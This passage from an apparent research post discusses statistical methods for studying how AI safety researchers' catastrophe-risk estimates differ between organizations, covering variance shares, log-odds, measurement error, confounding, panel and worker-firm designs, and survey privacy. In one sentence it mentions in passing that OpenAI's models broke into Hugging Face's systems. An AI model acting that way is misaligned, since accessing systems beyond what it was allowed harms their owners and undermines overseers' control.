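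For a claim about researchers at the five organizations that Bensinger's respondents named, the organizations are strata, and the gap between MIRI and the others adds no sampling error. For a claim about the whole field, they are closer to clusters, but the formula is then only a rough guide because Bensinger picked them by hand rather than at random. After correction for chance, differences between organizations account for about 54% of the variance in answers to the misalignment question. With a ρ of 0.54, the 27 answers carry as much information as seven or eight independent answers would.

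Almost all of that correlation comes from MIRI. Without MIRI, the remaining 22 answers would be worth about 22 independent ones. How precisely the 2021 average estimates the whole field's view therefore depends on how many other organizations differed from the rest as much as MIRI did, which can't be determined from a survey of five organizations.

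## How does the way beliefs and organizations are measured change the split?

The share of differences in belief that lies between organizations depends on the scale used for the estimates, how consistently people answer, how an organization is defined and how many people respond at each one. Changing the scale can lower that share from 83% to 53% without any change in beliefs. If a gap between two organizations remains after all these factors are checked, it may still exist only because they employ different kinds of people.

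### Percentage points or log-odds

Suppose organization A employs two researchers who put the risk at 0.01% and 10%, and organization B employs two who put it at 30% and 50%. A's mean is 5% and B's is 40%. The between-organization variance is 306 and the within-organization variance is 62, so 83% of the total variance is between organizations.

The alternative is to convert each probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), before calculating anything.

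| Organization | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | −9.21 |
| A | 10% | −2.20 |
| B | 30% | −0.85 |
| B | 50% | 0 |

The mean log-odds are now −5.70 and −0.42. The variance is 6.97 between organizations and 6.24 within them, so the between-organization share is 53%. A's two researchers are half as far apart as B's in percentage points, but their odds differ by a factor of about 1,100, compared with 2.3 for B's, so much of the disagreement on this scale is inside A.

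Percentage points suit questions about consequences, because cutting a risk by ten points prevents the same expected harm whether the risk started at 50% or 15%. Log-odds suit questions about evidence, because by Bayes' rule a given piece of evidence moves everybody's log-odds by the same amount. For example, evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't should take one person from 1% to 2.9% and another from 50% to 75%. The gap between two people's log-odds therefore measures how much evidence would bring one to the other's view.

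The choice of scale matters little when all the answers lie between about 20% and 80%, where the two scales are nearly proportional. It matters a great deal for data like those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives percentiles of the raw forecasts as risk per year. These correspond to a total AI extinction risk from 2023 to 2100 of about one in a million at the 5th percentile, 1% at the median and 37% at the 95th.

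In percentage points, the 95th percentile is 36 times as far from the median as the 5th percentile is, but in log-odds, more than two thirds of the distance between those percentiles lies below the median. An analyst using percentage points would therefore measure disagreement among worried people and treat everyone below 1% as practically identical.

An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds. Seven of the 163 forecasts of AI extinction in the tournament were exactly zero. The *Dispersion* analysis leaves them out, although its author supposes that these forecasters meant "astronomically low". Six of the seven came from superforecasters, so leaving them out makes superforecasters look more worried as a group than they were.

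An analyst can also replace each zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. If A's calmest researcher had answered 0% and the analyst recorded it as one in a million, the between share would be 46%. Recording it as one in a quadrillion would give 38%, and still smaller numbers would push the share toward a third. An analyst who uses log-odds should choose the replacement before seeing the results and also report the share under at least one other. Ranking the answers from lowest to highest requires no replacement and gives a share of 80% here, but it treats the step from 0.01% to 10% as equal to the step from 30% to 50%.

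Very low answers are also imprecise, since few people can say whether they mean 0.01% or 0.1%. That difference leaves the share in percentage points at 83% but moves the share in log-odds from 53% to 60%. Safety researchers' answers in the 2021 survey ran from 2% to 98%, so converting them to log-odds needs no replacement values, and reporting both scales has no downside.

### Answers that change from day to day

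Many respondents in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* wrote that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or might change with more thought. One answered 50% to the misalignment question but thought the answer would be more like 15% under the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 56%, or 38% if the question was meant literally.

Random error of this kind makes colleagues look more divided than they are. Suppose the true variance is 100 between organizations and 300 within them, so the between-organization share is 25%. Suppose also that each person's answer differs from their settled view by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. In large organizations these errors average out, so the between-organization variance stays at 100. The within-organization variance rises by 10 squared, to 400, and the between-organization share falls to 100/500, or 20%.

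Asking the same people again a few weeks later allows a correction. If nobody's settled view has changed, the two answers differ only by error, and the variance of that difference is twice the error variance:

error variance = variance of (second answer − first answer) / 2

In the example, the differences have a variance of 200, so the error variance is half that, or 100. Subtracting this from the within-organization variance raises the between-organization share from 20% back to 25%. Dividing the observed share by the reliability, the proportion of total variance that is not error, gives the same result: 20% / 0.8 = 25%.

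News between the two rounds can distort this correction. If it raises everyone's second answer by 10 points, an analyst who averages the squared differences without first subtracting the average change gets an error variance of 150 and a "corrected" share of 29%. *Intraclass correlation*, a paper on measuring agreement between repeated measurements, gives a related warning against using the simplest formula when one set of measurements is systematically higher than another.

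Memory causes the opposite error, because people who recall their first answer may repeat it, mistakes included. If the errors in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated error variance is only 50 and the corrected share only 22%. Asking twice also fails to detect a misreading that a person makes both times. The respondent who wavered between 50% and 15% might well have answered 50% again, so clearer definitions would help more in that case than a second round.

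Bensinger asked each question once, so the size of the random error among safety researchers is unknown. Other fields suggest that it could be substantial. *Do We Overestimate the Within-Variability?*, a paper on measurement error, cites research in which at least 40% of the variation in many psychological measures came from the same person's scores varying over time, though some of that was real change. In the forecasting tournament, however, Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion did not materially move either side's views. The gap between specialists and superforecasters was evidently stable, but individual forecasts could still have been noisy, since random errors largely cancel out in a group's average.

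Averaging an organization's responses does not cancel out errors that colleagues share. If everyone at one organization discusses the question and settles on a broad reading of "catastrophe", the organization's mean risk estimate rises, and the gap between it and other organizations looks like a difference in belief about AI.

### Teams, companies and sectors

Suppose each organization in the three-to-one arrangement of eight researchers divides its four people into two teams of two. However A pairs its staff, one team has two people at 10% and the other has one at 10% and one at 50%. In B, one team has two people at 50% and the other has one at 50% and one at 10%. The four team means are 10%, 30%, 30% and 50%, and the variance between them is 200. Grouping the researchers by team instead of by organization therefore doubles the between share from 25% to 50%.

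Splitting organizations into teams can never lower the raw share, because variance between an organization's teams then counts as variance between groups. With one person per team, the share would be 100%. A researcher comparing a survey of companies with one of teams could therefore report a growing division that comes entirely from the finer labels. In this example, Kremer and Maskin's correction for chance gives 12.5% both before and after the split, so the extra 25 points are no more than random pairing would produce.

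Merging organizations into one category can lower the share of variation in beliefs that falls between categories. Suppose everyone at one lab answers 10%, everyone at an equally large lab answers 50%, and everyone at a university group answers 30%. If the two labs are merged, both categories have a mean of 30% and the between share is zero, even though no two people at different organizations agree.

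In the 2021 answers to the misalignment question, grouping the five organizations into a lab, nonprofits and universities similarly cuts the between-group share of the variation from 61% to 37%.

A nested split avoids having to choose one level. The analyst applies the law of total variance repeatedly, first to sectors, then to organizations inside each sector, then to teams inside each organization:

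total variance = between sectors + between organizations in a sector + between teams in an organization + between teammates

The 2021 survey did not record teams, so the table combines the last two parts as variance among colleagues. The final column shows the average result from randomly shuffled labels.

| Where the disagreement lies | Variance | Share of total | Expected from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
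| Between sectors | 266 | 37% | 8% |
| Between organizations in the same sector | 175 | 24% | 8% |
| Among colleagues | 281 | 39% | 85% |

Almost all of the 175 comes from the gap between the two nonprofits, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. MIRI also produces most of the difference between sectors, because it raises the nonprofit average. Without its five respondents, sectors account for only 7% of the remaining variance, slightly less than random labels would give. The data therefore support the conclusion that MIRI is more worried than labs and universities, but not that nonprofits as a group are, even though the 37% alone might suggest it.

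Nested splits need a lot of data. *Sample Size Issues and Power* (Newsom, 2019) advises that in such analyses the number of groups generally matters more than the number of people in each, and that most simple models run without trouble given 50 or more groups of about five to ten people. The 2021 data have only five groups.

### People who fit more than one label

Some researchers work at two organizations. If A's worried researcher in the three-to-one arrangement also works half-time at B, the between share is 25% when that person is counted only at A and 60% when they are counted only at B. Splitting their weight equally gives 40%. Equal weights are usually the fairest choice because the analyst doesn't have to guess which post matters more, and the law of total variance still holds with fractional weights. Creating a separate "A and B" category would add a group with one member and therefore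 no internal disagreement.

The views of people who recently changed jobs may be shaped more by their old employer than by their new one. Their employer on the day of the survey is the right label for describing the field at that time, but also recording their previous employer and the date of the move allows other analyses. The 2021 results don't identify the people who had just left OpenAI, so nobody can now test whether their views resembled those of their former colleagues.

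The choice that matters most may be whether to count a company's safety staff or all its staff. Olson's headcounts imply that about 3% of employees at four large labs work on safety. If safety staff everywhere put the risk at 40% and other employees put it at 10%, a lab's overall mean would be about 11%, while a nonprofit that employs only safety researchers would have a mean of 40%. The 29-point gap would come entirely from including the lab's other employees, since safety researchers at both places would give the same estimate.

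### Correcting for small groups

The chance effect that the random-label benchmark measures also inflates the between-organization share when organizations really do differ. Suppose the true variance is 100 between organizations and 300 within them, and a survey reaches four people at each of many organizations. Each sample mean varies around its organization's true mean with a variance of 300/4, or 75, so the sample means have a variance of about 175 instead of 100. The four answers are also closer to their own sample mean than to the true one, so the within-organization part shrinks from 300 to about 225. The raw between-organization share is then about 175/400, or 44%, although the true share is 100/400, or 25%.

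Statisticians call the raw share eta-squared. Bliese and Halverson (1998), in *Group-Size and Measures of Group-Level Properties*, warned that it can give biased estimates of how much groups differ. The usual remedy in organizational research is the intraclass correlation, or ICC(1), which starts from two "mean squares". With n people at each of J organizations, the between mean square is n times the sum of the organizations' squared distances from the overall mean, divided by J − 1. The within mean square is the sum of everyone's squared distances from their organization's mean, divided by the number of people minus J. Then:

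ICC(1) = (between mean square − within mean square) / (between mean square + (n − 1) × within mean square)

In the example, the between mean square is about 4 × 175 = 700. The within mean square is about 300, because dividing by three instead of four for every four people corrects for the shrinkage. The formula gives (700 − 300)/(700 + 3 × 300) = 400/1,600, which matches the true 25%.

Omega-squared is an alternative for when the surveyed organizations are the only ones of interest. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for psychologists, gives its formula and calls it at best a less biased estimate:

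omega-squared = (J − 1) × (between mean square − within mean square) / (total sum of squares + within mean square)

For the misalignment question and the five organizations, the between mean square is about 2,977, the within mean square is 345 and the total sum of squares is 19,494. The raw between-organization share is 61%. Omega-squared is 4 × (2,977 − 345)/(19,494 + 345), or 53%. Kremer and Maskin's correction, which statisticians call epsilon-squared, gives 54%.

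ICC(1), adjusted for the unequal group sizes, is 60%. It is higher than omega-squared because it treats the five organizations as a random sample from a larger population, and a sample of five tends to vary less than the population it came from. Bensinger chose the organizations by hand, so omega-squared is easier to defend here.

Even 53% is very high compared with ordinary workplaces. Bliese and colleagues note that for common measures such as well-being, ICC(1) is often below 5%. A higher figure for risk beliefs is not surprising, since some safety organizations exist because their founders expected a catastrophe, whereas employers don't usually recruit people for their level of well-being. With four respondents per organization, a true share of 5% would produce a raw share of about 29%, so an uncorrected figure can greatly overstate the differences between organizations.

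Among the four organizations other than MIRI, omega-squared is −4%. Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero, but anyone averaging several surveys should keep them, because raising only the estimates that came out too low would bring back the upward bias.

### Role, seniority and familiarity with the arguments

Suppose that at both A and B, junior staff put the risk at 20% and senior staff put it at 40%. A's staff are three quarters junior and B's are three quarters senior. The mean estimates are then 25% and 35%, and the between share is 25%, even though staff of the same seniority give the same estimate at both organizations. Statisticians call this confounding, because seniority affects the estimates and also differs between the organizations.

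Samuel Marks's remark that senior people at Anthropic tend to be more concerned makes this example plausible, and role or exposure to the arguments could have the same effect. Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry or because worried people look for them. Either way, an organization whose staff have read the literature would probably report higher estimates than one whose staff have not.

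A regression can compare like with like:

estimate = constant + organization effect + role effect + b × seniority + c × familiarity + remainder

The regression estimates an effect for each organization and role relative to a reference category, fitting all the effects together to make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible. In the example with A and B, it attributes the whole difference to seniority and none to the organizations. If B's staff were instead 10 points more worried than A's at each level of seniority, the raw gap would be 20 points, and the regression would attribute 10 to the organization and 10 to B's larger share of senior people.

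To test whether employers matter at all, an analyst can fit the model with and without the organization effects and compare R², the proportion of variance that the model explains. With organization labels alone, R² is the raw between-organization share. If the other variables are in the model first, the increase in R² from adding the labels measures how much more variance employers explain. That increase is also biased upward in small samples, so the analyst should compare it with the increases from many random shuffles of the employers' names among people of the same role, seniority and familiarity.

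The 2021 survey allows only a small part of this test because it did not record seniority or familiarity. Comparing only technical researchers leaves MIRI's lead on the research question almost unchanged. Even with the missing data, a full regression would give very imprecise estimates, since it would include several extra variables and only 27 people from five organizations.

Some organizations may also have no staff comparable to those at other organizations. If organization A employed only junior people and organization B only senior ones, no regression could separate the effect of seniority from that of the employer. Separating them would require answers from organizations that employ both junior and senior people.

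Controlling for more variables can also hide a real effect of the employer. If MIRI's researchers know the arguments for catastrophe because they discuss them at work, familiarity is one way MIRI influences its staff, and controlling for it removes that influence from the estimated effect of the organization. Familiarity gained before hiring does not have this problem, so a survey should ask what respondents had read before they joined as well as what they know now.

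## What data would separate sorting from persuasion and departure?

A yearly survey of the same people could separate sorting, persuasion and departure if it recorded what they believed before an employer hired them and kept track of those who left. Nobody has published such a survey of AI safety researchers. The data from 2025 and 2026 all lack some of the necessary information, usually the respondents' employers or their earlier beliefs.

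### A roster that nobody drops off

The study starts with a roster of everyone doing safety research on a given date, listing each person's employer, role and starting date. The organizers decide who counts before they see any answers. Newcomers join the roster in the year they enter the field. People who leave the field stay on it, because the study needs them to test for selective exit.

Everyone answers the same question each year, about the chance of catastrophe either before 2100 or within the next ten years. The first version covers slightly less time each year, and the second covers a new period. Either works, because people who change jobs and people who stay answer on the same date. Switching between versions partway through would ruin the comparison.

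It also helps to ask people for their risk estimates under stated conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. For the period to 2100, the median expert answered 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly by 2030. Suppose someone holds both figures, thinks only these two scenarios are possible, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%. Their overall estimate rises from 3.6% to 6.8%, although they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous either scenario is. A researcher who joins a lab and sees its unreleased models could easily revise their estimate this way. A single question about overall risk would not distinguish this revision from being persuaded that alignment is harder than it looked.

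Researchers would need to record people's beliefs while they are still students or fellowship participants, ideally before they apply anywhere, because candidates may adjust their answers to suit an employer. Following unsuccessful applicants as well would show whether worried people don't apply to a company, don't get offers from it, or turn its offers down. Employers do screen for attitudes. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money because Dario Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. This question could indirectly filter on risk beliefs if people who come for the pay tend to be less worried about risk.

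### What each explanation predicts

| What the study compares | Sorting | Assimilation | Selective exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers' estimates before the move | Already close to the new employer's mean | No closer to the new employer's mean than their old colleagues' estimates | No prediction |
| Movers' estimates after the move | Change no more than other people's | Shift toward the new employer's mean | No prediction |
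| Last estimates of people who leave the field | Same as everyone else's | Same as everyone else's | Higher or lower than everyone else's |
| Distribution of belief in the field | Stable | Usually narrows | Shifts away from the leavers' views |

A study of people who change employers needs to compare them with people who stay, because news can change everyone's risk estimates in the same year. If estimates rose by 2 points among those who stayed and by 7 among those who moved to more worried organizations, the new employers can account for at most 5 points of the increase.

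With a roster, researchers can split the change in an organization's mean risk estimate exactly into its causes. For example, an organization of 40 people might start with a mean of 30%. Over a year, eight people who averaged 15% leave, and eight who averaged 45% before they were hired replace them. The 32 who stay raise their estimates by 2 points each, as do people who stayed at other organizations, and the new hires raise theirs by 5. The mean ends at 38.6%. Of the 8.6-point increase, replacing the leavers accounts for 6 points, news for 2, and persuasion of the new hires for 0.6.

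Nobody could learn this from the two means alone. The roster also shows where the eight leavers went and where their replacements came from, which separates sorting from selective exit.

The study can test for selective exit without surveying leavers again. It already has their last estimates, and a public profile usually shows whether someone now works at another safety organization or outside AI safety.

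Detecting assimilation requires surveys that are closer together, given to new hires before their first day, after three months and after a year. Some organizations have obvious channels for assimilation. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how Amodei leads staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company. If these influence new hires, their views should move toward Amodei's, which may differ from the average among their colleagues. A study that looked only for movement toward the average could miss this change.

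### When the belief changes before the job

Suppose a researcher at a lab puts the risk from AI at 20% in an annual survey in January. In April an incident convinces them that the risk is 50%. In June they join a nonprofit whose staff average 50%, and the following January they answer 50%. Because the survey has only the two January answers, the researcher appears to have fully adopted their new colleagues' view, although the incident changed their mind before they joined.

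Also asking people when they resign or accept an offer, before their first day in the new job, solves most of this problem, because researchers can then see that the rise came before the move. The change in April is then a response to news, which changes the field's distribution, and the move in June is sorting, which doesn't.

Josh Engels may be a real case, since recent events had reportedly deepened his concern before he left Google DeepMind for METR.

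Even an answer given on the day of resignation can mislead, because someone about to change jobs may have spent months talking to future colleagues. Moves that people didn't choose are more informative, which is why labour economists study factory closures and mass layoffs. AI safety had a similar case in 2024, when FHI closed and its staff had to leave regardless of their beliefs, though they still chose where to go next. Ten people at FHI had given estimates in Bensinger's survey three years earlier, but he published the answers without names, so outside researchers can't connect them to anything those people said later.

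### How economists separate workers from firms

Economists have faced nearly the same problem with pay. High wages at a firm may mean that it pays everyone well or that it employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. In *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (1999), Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis separated the two explanations by looking at people who change jobs. If someone's pay rises when they switch firms, the worker is the same, so the firm must account for the difference.

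Applied to beliefs, the model is:

estimate = person's own level + employer's influence + that year's news + error

A person's own level goes with them to every job. The employer's influence applies to everyone who works there. Averaging over an organization's staff removes most of the error, which leaves three parts:

between-organization variance = variance of the organizations' average own levels + variance of their influence + 2 × covariance of the two

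Suppose the mean risk estimates at two equally large organizations are 20% and 40%, so the variance between them is 100. People who move from the first to the second rise by 5 points more than people who stay, and those who move the other way fall by 5. The employers' influence then explains 5 points of the 20-point gap, and differences between the people they employ explain the other 15. The variance of 100 divides into about 56 for people's own levels, 6 for the employers' influence and 38 for the covariance term.

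Song and colleagues had traced about two thirds of the growth in American earnings inequality to differences between firms. In *Firming Up Inequality* (2019), they explained that part by fitting the worker-and-firm model to Social Security records from successive periods of several years. The differences in what firms paid comparable workers had not grown. The increase between firms came from changes in who worked where. About half arose because high earners became more likely to work for high-paying firms, and about half because they became more likely to work with one another.

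Their vocabulary can confuse readers who come from the debate about beliefs. They use "segregation" for the second pattern, which corresponds to sorting by risk estimate. They use "sorting" for a different pattern, which for beliefs would mean that worried people join organizations that make everyone more worried.

The split of the variance, the use of movers and the comparison over time all carry over to risk estimates, but several assumptions about pay do not. A firm's pay policy stops affecting workers when they leave, so in the wage model a move from A to B has the opposite effect of a move from B to A. In *Workplace Heterogeneity and the Rise of West German Wage Inequality* (2013), Card, Heining and Kline found roughly that pattern for German workers. But a researcher who learns a convincing argument at one organization takes it to the next. If people's estimates rise by 10 points when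 they join a worried organization and don't fall when they leave, the plain wage model will average the two changes and put the organization's influence at 5 points. The analyst needs to include past employers as well as the present one.

Colleagues' beliefs also make up the employer's influence, so each new hire changes it slightly, whereas economists can treat a firm's pay policy as fixed for a few years. Tax records of wages also include workers who wouldn't answer a survey, while a survey of beliefs would miss them.

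### Why a few movers give the wrong answer

The model's estimates of employers' influence depend entirely on people who move between employers, and with few movers they can suggest influence where none exists. Suppose neither of two employers influences people's answers, and each person's answer varies from year to year by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between one person's answers in two different years then has a variance of 200. With four movers, the estimated difference in influence between the employers has a standard error of √(200/4), or about 7 points. With 50 movers, the standard error is 2 points.

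Random errors cancel out over many estimates, but they still inflate the variance of influence because it is calculated from squares, which don't cancel out. If the means at these two employers are again 20% and 40%, the correct split is 100 for own levels and zero for both influence and the covariance. With four movers, the average result is 112.5 for own levels, 12.5 for influence and −25 for the covariance. The covariance is negative because overestimating an employer's influence lowers the estimated own levels of its staff by the same amount.

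Economists call this limited mobility bias. Bonhomme and colleagues examined it for the United States and several European countries in *How Much Should We Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (2023). After correcting for it, they found that firms explained less of the inequality in pay, and that high earners were more concentrated at high-paying firms, than the uncorrected estimates had suggested.

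Few people move between AI safety organizations. Comparing all 67 active organizations on Stephen McAleese's list of technical safety groups would require at least 66 movers to link them into one network. If a tenth of the 604 people on the list changed employers within the field each year, there would be about 60 movers, many of them moving between the same few places. Researchers could combine several years of moves and sort organizations into a handful of groups by their starting means. Grouping loses some detail because the model then treats all the organizations in a group as having the same influence.

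### How many people it takes

Risk estimates vary a lot, which makes gaps between organizations hard to detect. Among attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the standard deviation was 24 points. To detect a true gap of d points between two organizations, each needs this many respondents:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (24/d)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the gap (the study's power) at 80%. The required n is about 90 for a gap of 10 points and about 360 for a gap of 5 points.

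By McAleese's count, no AI company had 90 technical safety staff in 2025, and many nonprofits have far fewer than Anthropic's 40. But the formula assumes a small sample from a large population. When a survey reaches most of an organization's staff, the sampling error is small because it comes only from the people who didn't answer. The formula's sampling variance should be multiplied by the share of staff who didn't answer. The table shows this for two organizations of 40 people.

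| Answers from each organization | Smallest gap with 80% power | Error in one mean if silent staff differ by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 30 of 40 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 36 of 40 | 5 points | 2 points |
| 40 of 40 | Any gap | None |

Effort spent on the last few people at each organization is therefore worth more than adding another organization where half the staff reply.

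Responses from everyone at both organizations would establish the size of the gap, but the gap could still be due to chance. If 80 people were divided at random between the two organizations, the organizations' means would differ by 10 points or more about 6% of the time.

Changes in a person's answers are easier to detect than differences between people, because each person serves as their own comparison. If answers a year apart have a correlation of 0.8, the change between them has a standard deviation of about 15 points. Detecting a 5-point shift toward the new employer's mean then requires about 72 movers, assuming the data include many more people who stayed. If 60 people move each year and four fifths of them answer both times, it would take a year and a half of moves to reach that number.

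The study would need about 45 leavers to detect a 10-point difference between them and everyone else. But if 45 people who differed by that much left a field of 604, the mean would change by only about three quarters of a point. Selective exit could continue for years before it was visible in the field's average, so the study has to examine the leavers directly.

### Keeping the answers private

Near-complete coverage makes it harder to keep responses anonymous. Suppose a team of ten has a mean estimate of 30%, one person leaves, and next year's report gives the remaining nine a mean of 25%. If nobody changed their mind, anyone can work out that the person who left had estimated 75%. The study would have to withhold results for small teams, avoid publishing an organization's mean just before and just after one departure, and release mainly model results that combine many organizations.

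Staff also have reasons to understate or overstate their risk estimates. Reuters, in the story carried by The Jerusalem Post, reported that Anthropic planned to warn IPO investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. An employee with shares might not want a high personal estimate to become public during the IPO, while someone at a nonprofit that raises money to prevent catastrophe might not want to admit to an estimate of 1%.

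Pressure of this kind can look like assimilation. Someone who has always believed the risk is 30% might report 15% while working at a lab and 30% after moving to a nonprofit. Their reported estimate would shift toward the new employer's mean just after the move, as it would if their new colleagues had persuaded them.

A survey can use a coin toss to mask individual answers. Each person tosses a coin privately. On heads they say truthfully whether their estimate is above 10%, and on tails they say yes regardless, so a yes doesn't reveal anyone's view. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from tails and 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. If this method gives a much higher share among lab staff than the ordinary question does, they are probably understating their estimates when asked directly. The method roughly doubles the standard error and can't track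 individuals over time, so it can only supplement the yearly question.

A third party that no employer controls should hold the answers. One body could keep the names and another the estimates, with a code linking each person's answers across years. Employers would help complete the roster but would never see who had replied. Funding could also create a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy, for instance, has paid for surveys of AI experts but was also one of the organizations in Bensinger's survey, so it would be an awkward sole funder of a study comparing its own staff with others.

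### A panel without employers

The Forecasting Research Institute already does the hardest part of such a study, which is surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, which began in June 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that repeated questioning may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

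The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave, nine months apart, to its first repeated question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels, but in the combined group, 15% of people raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Surveying different people each time would have shown the small change in the average but missed most of the changes in individual answers.

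The panel's results don't compare organizations. Murphy and colleagues compare computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and find few differences in their forecasts. The 2026 reports don't break down results by employer either. The institute evidently knows where its panelists work, since it counted 20 who were at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. It could easily record job changes too, but those 20 people average only four per company. With a standard deviation of 24 points, groups that small could reliably show only gaps of almost 50 points or more.

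Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty about what will happen. The 51% could be mistaken for the share of variation between organizations, but it measures differences between individual people.

Participation also varies. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 of the 339 experts, including 57 of the 76 from industry, the lowest response rate of any category. Someone who stops answering may have left the field, moved to an employer that discourages surveys, or become busy. Researchers could distinguish these cases with a roster that included job records.

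The question about catastrophe could still be useful if the institute repeats it and asks panelists who employs them. The panel answered it in May and June 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and before Jacob Coxon resigned, so those answers would serve as a baseline. Most of the panelists are not safety researchers, though, so the institute would need to recruit many more people from that field to study it.

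### One company's staff

Anthropic has shown that a company can survey a large part of its staff quickly. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's employees with American adults. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, 1,334 employees from all departments answered within four days in August. More than half thought that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of the work they do now. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs.

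The published questions cover what AI will be able to do, how people will use it and what will happen to jobs, but not the probability of a catastrophe. A survey of one company also can't measure differences between organizations. The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public could come from who applies to work there, whom Anthropic hires or what people see once they arrive. Sacher and colleagues' comparison with the public can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked the staff the same questions before they joined.

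In the September follow-up, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 7,613 American adults the same questions, and the share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. Because the follow-up used a new sample instead of returning to the same people, it shows how the overall share changed but not who changed their mind.

Anthropic has records of individual employees over time, which Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) used in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* to find that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Linking each employee's yearly answers about risk in the same way would be technically simple, but employees would have good reason to want someone other than their employer to do it.

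Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior posts made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring. If senior staff at the company are more worried about AI risk, as Samuel Marks believes, this shift alone would slowly raise the average level of worry there.

### What signatures leave out

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the statement did not ask any company to slow down now. It had 1,324 signatures within days, according to software developer Simon Willison.

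The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. To compare how worried each company's staff are, these counts would need to be divided by the number of people at each company who could have signed. Anthropic had at least 1,334 employees in August, since that many answered its survey, so at most about 40% had signed by 28 July. Google's rate depends on whether its count is divided by the staff of Google DeepMind or of the whole of Google, and the signers include people from both. The signers also include recruiters and sales staff as well as safety researchers.

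Even the right denominators wouldn't show why the other employees didn't sign. Some disagreed with the statement, and others will have worried about their jobs or never seen it. Support from company leaders may also have affected how many people signed. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed the statement. A signature from someone whose boss has signed is weaker evidence of a private belief than a signature that carries some risk.

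A signature also doesn't show the signer's estimate of the risk. Rohin Shah, Evan Hubinger and Jason Wolfe all signed the same text, though they have said different things about the risk.

The list's one use for the missing study is that it records where 867 named people worked on a particular date. It includes Coxon at Anthropic and Engels at Google, who both left within two months. Researchers could follow the others to see who moves, but most of them have no risk estimate from before they joined. Joe Carlsmith, who appears on the list as an Anthropic employee, is an exception. He published his 5% estimate in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy and raised it to more than 10% the following year. The increase came before he moved to Anthropic, so working there can't have caused it.

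### What resignations leave out

Coxon is almost the reverse case, with a well-documented departure but no public series of earlier estimates. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports Coxon's complaint that Anthropic was racing toward superintelligence because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab. That explains an objection to the company's strategy, but it doesn't show whether Coxon was already this worried when leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, became more worried among Anthropic's staff, or changed their mind after the events of that summer. Any of these histories, which correspond to sorting, assimilation and a response to news, could have led to the resignation.

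Researchers also can't tell from public departures alone whether worried people leave more often. That requires the risk estimates of everyone who left in the same period, including those who left quietly, and of those who stayed. Press reports are an incomplete record because journalists seldom cover people who leave an AI company after deciding the risk is small.

Collections of testimony have the same limitation. The Jerusalem Post describes videos that the safety nonprofit Palisade Research gathered, in which current and former employees of AI companies explain their concerns. One participant, Geoffrey Irving, worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind before co-founding a nonprofit, which is the kind of career the study would follow. But the videos were meant to let worried people speak to the public, so they can't be used to estimate how common such people are.

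People may give reasons for leaving that have nothing to do with risk estimates. Rosie Campbell, now at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, told Reuters that before leaving OpenAI in 2024 she had found the company increasingly siloed and its direction harder to influence. Two colleagues with the same risk estimate could disagree about whether that was a reason to leave. Her move would look like sorting by belief in a study that recorded only who moved from a lab to a nonprofit, but her stated reason was about how much she could change from inside.
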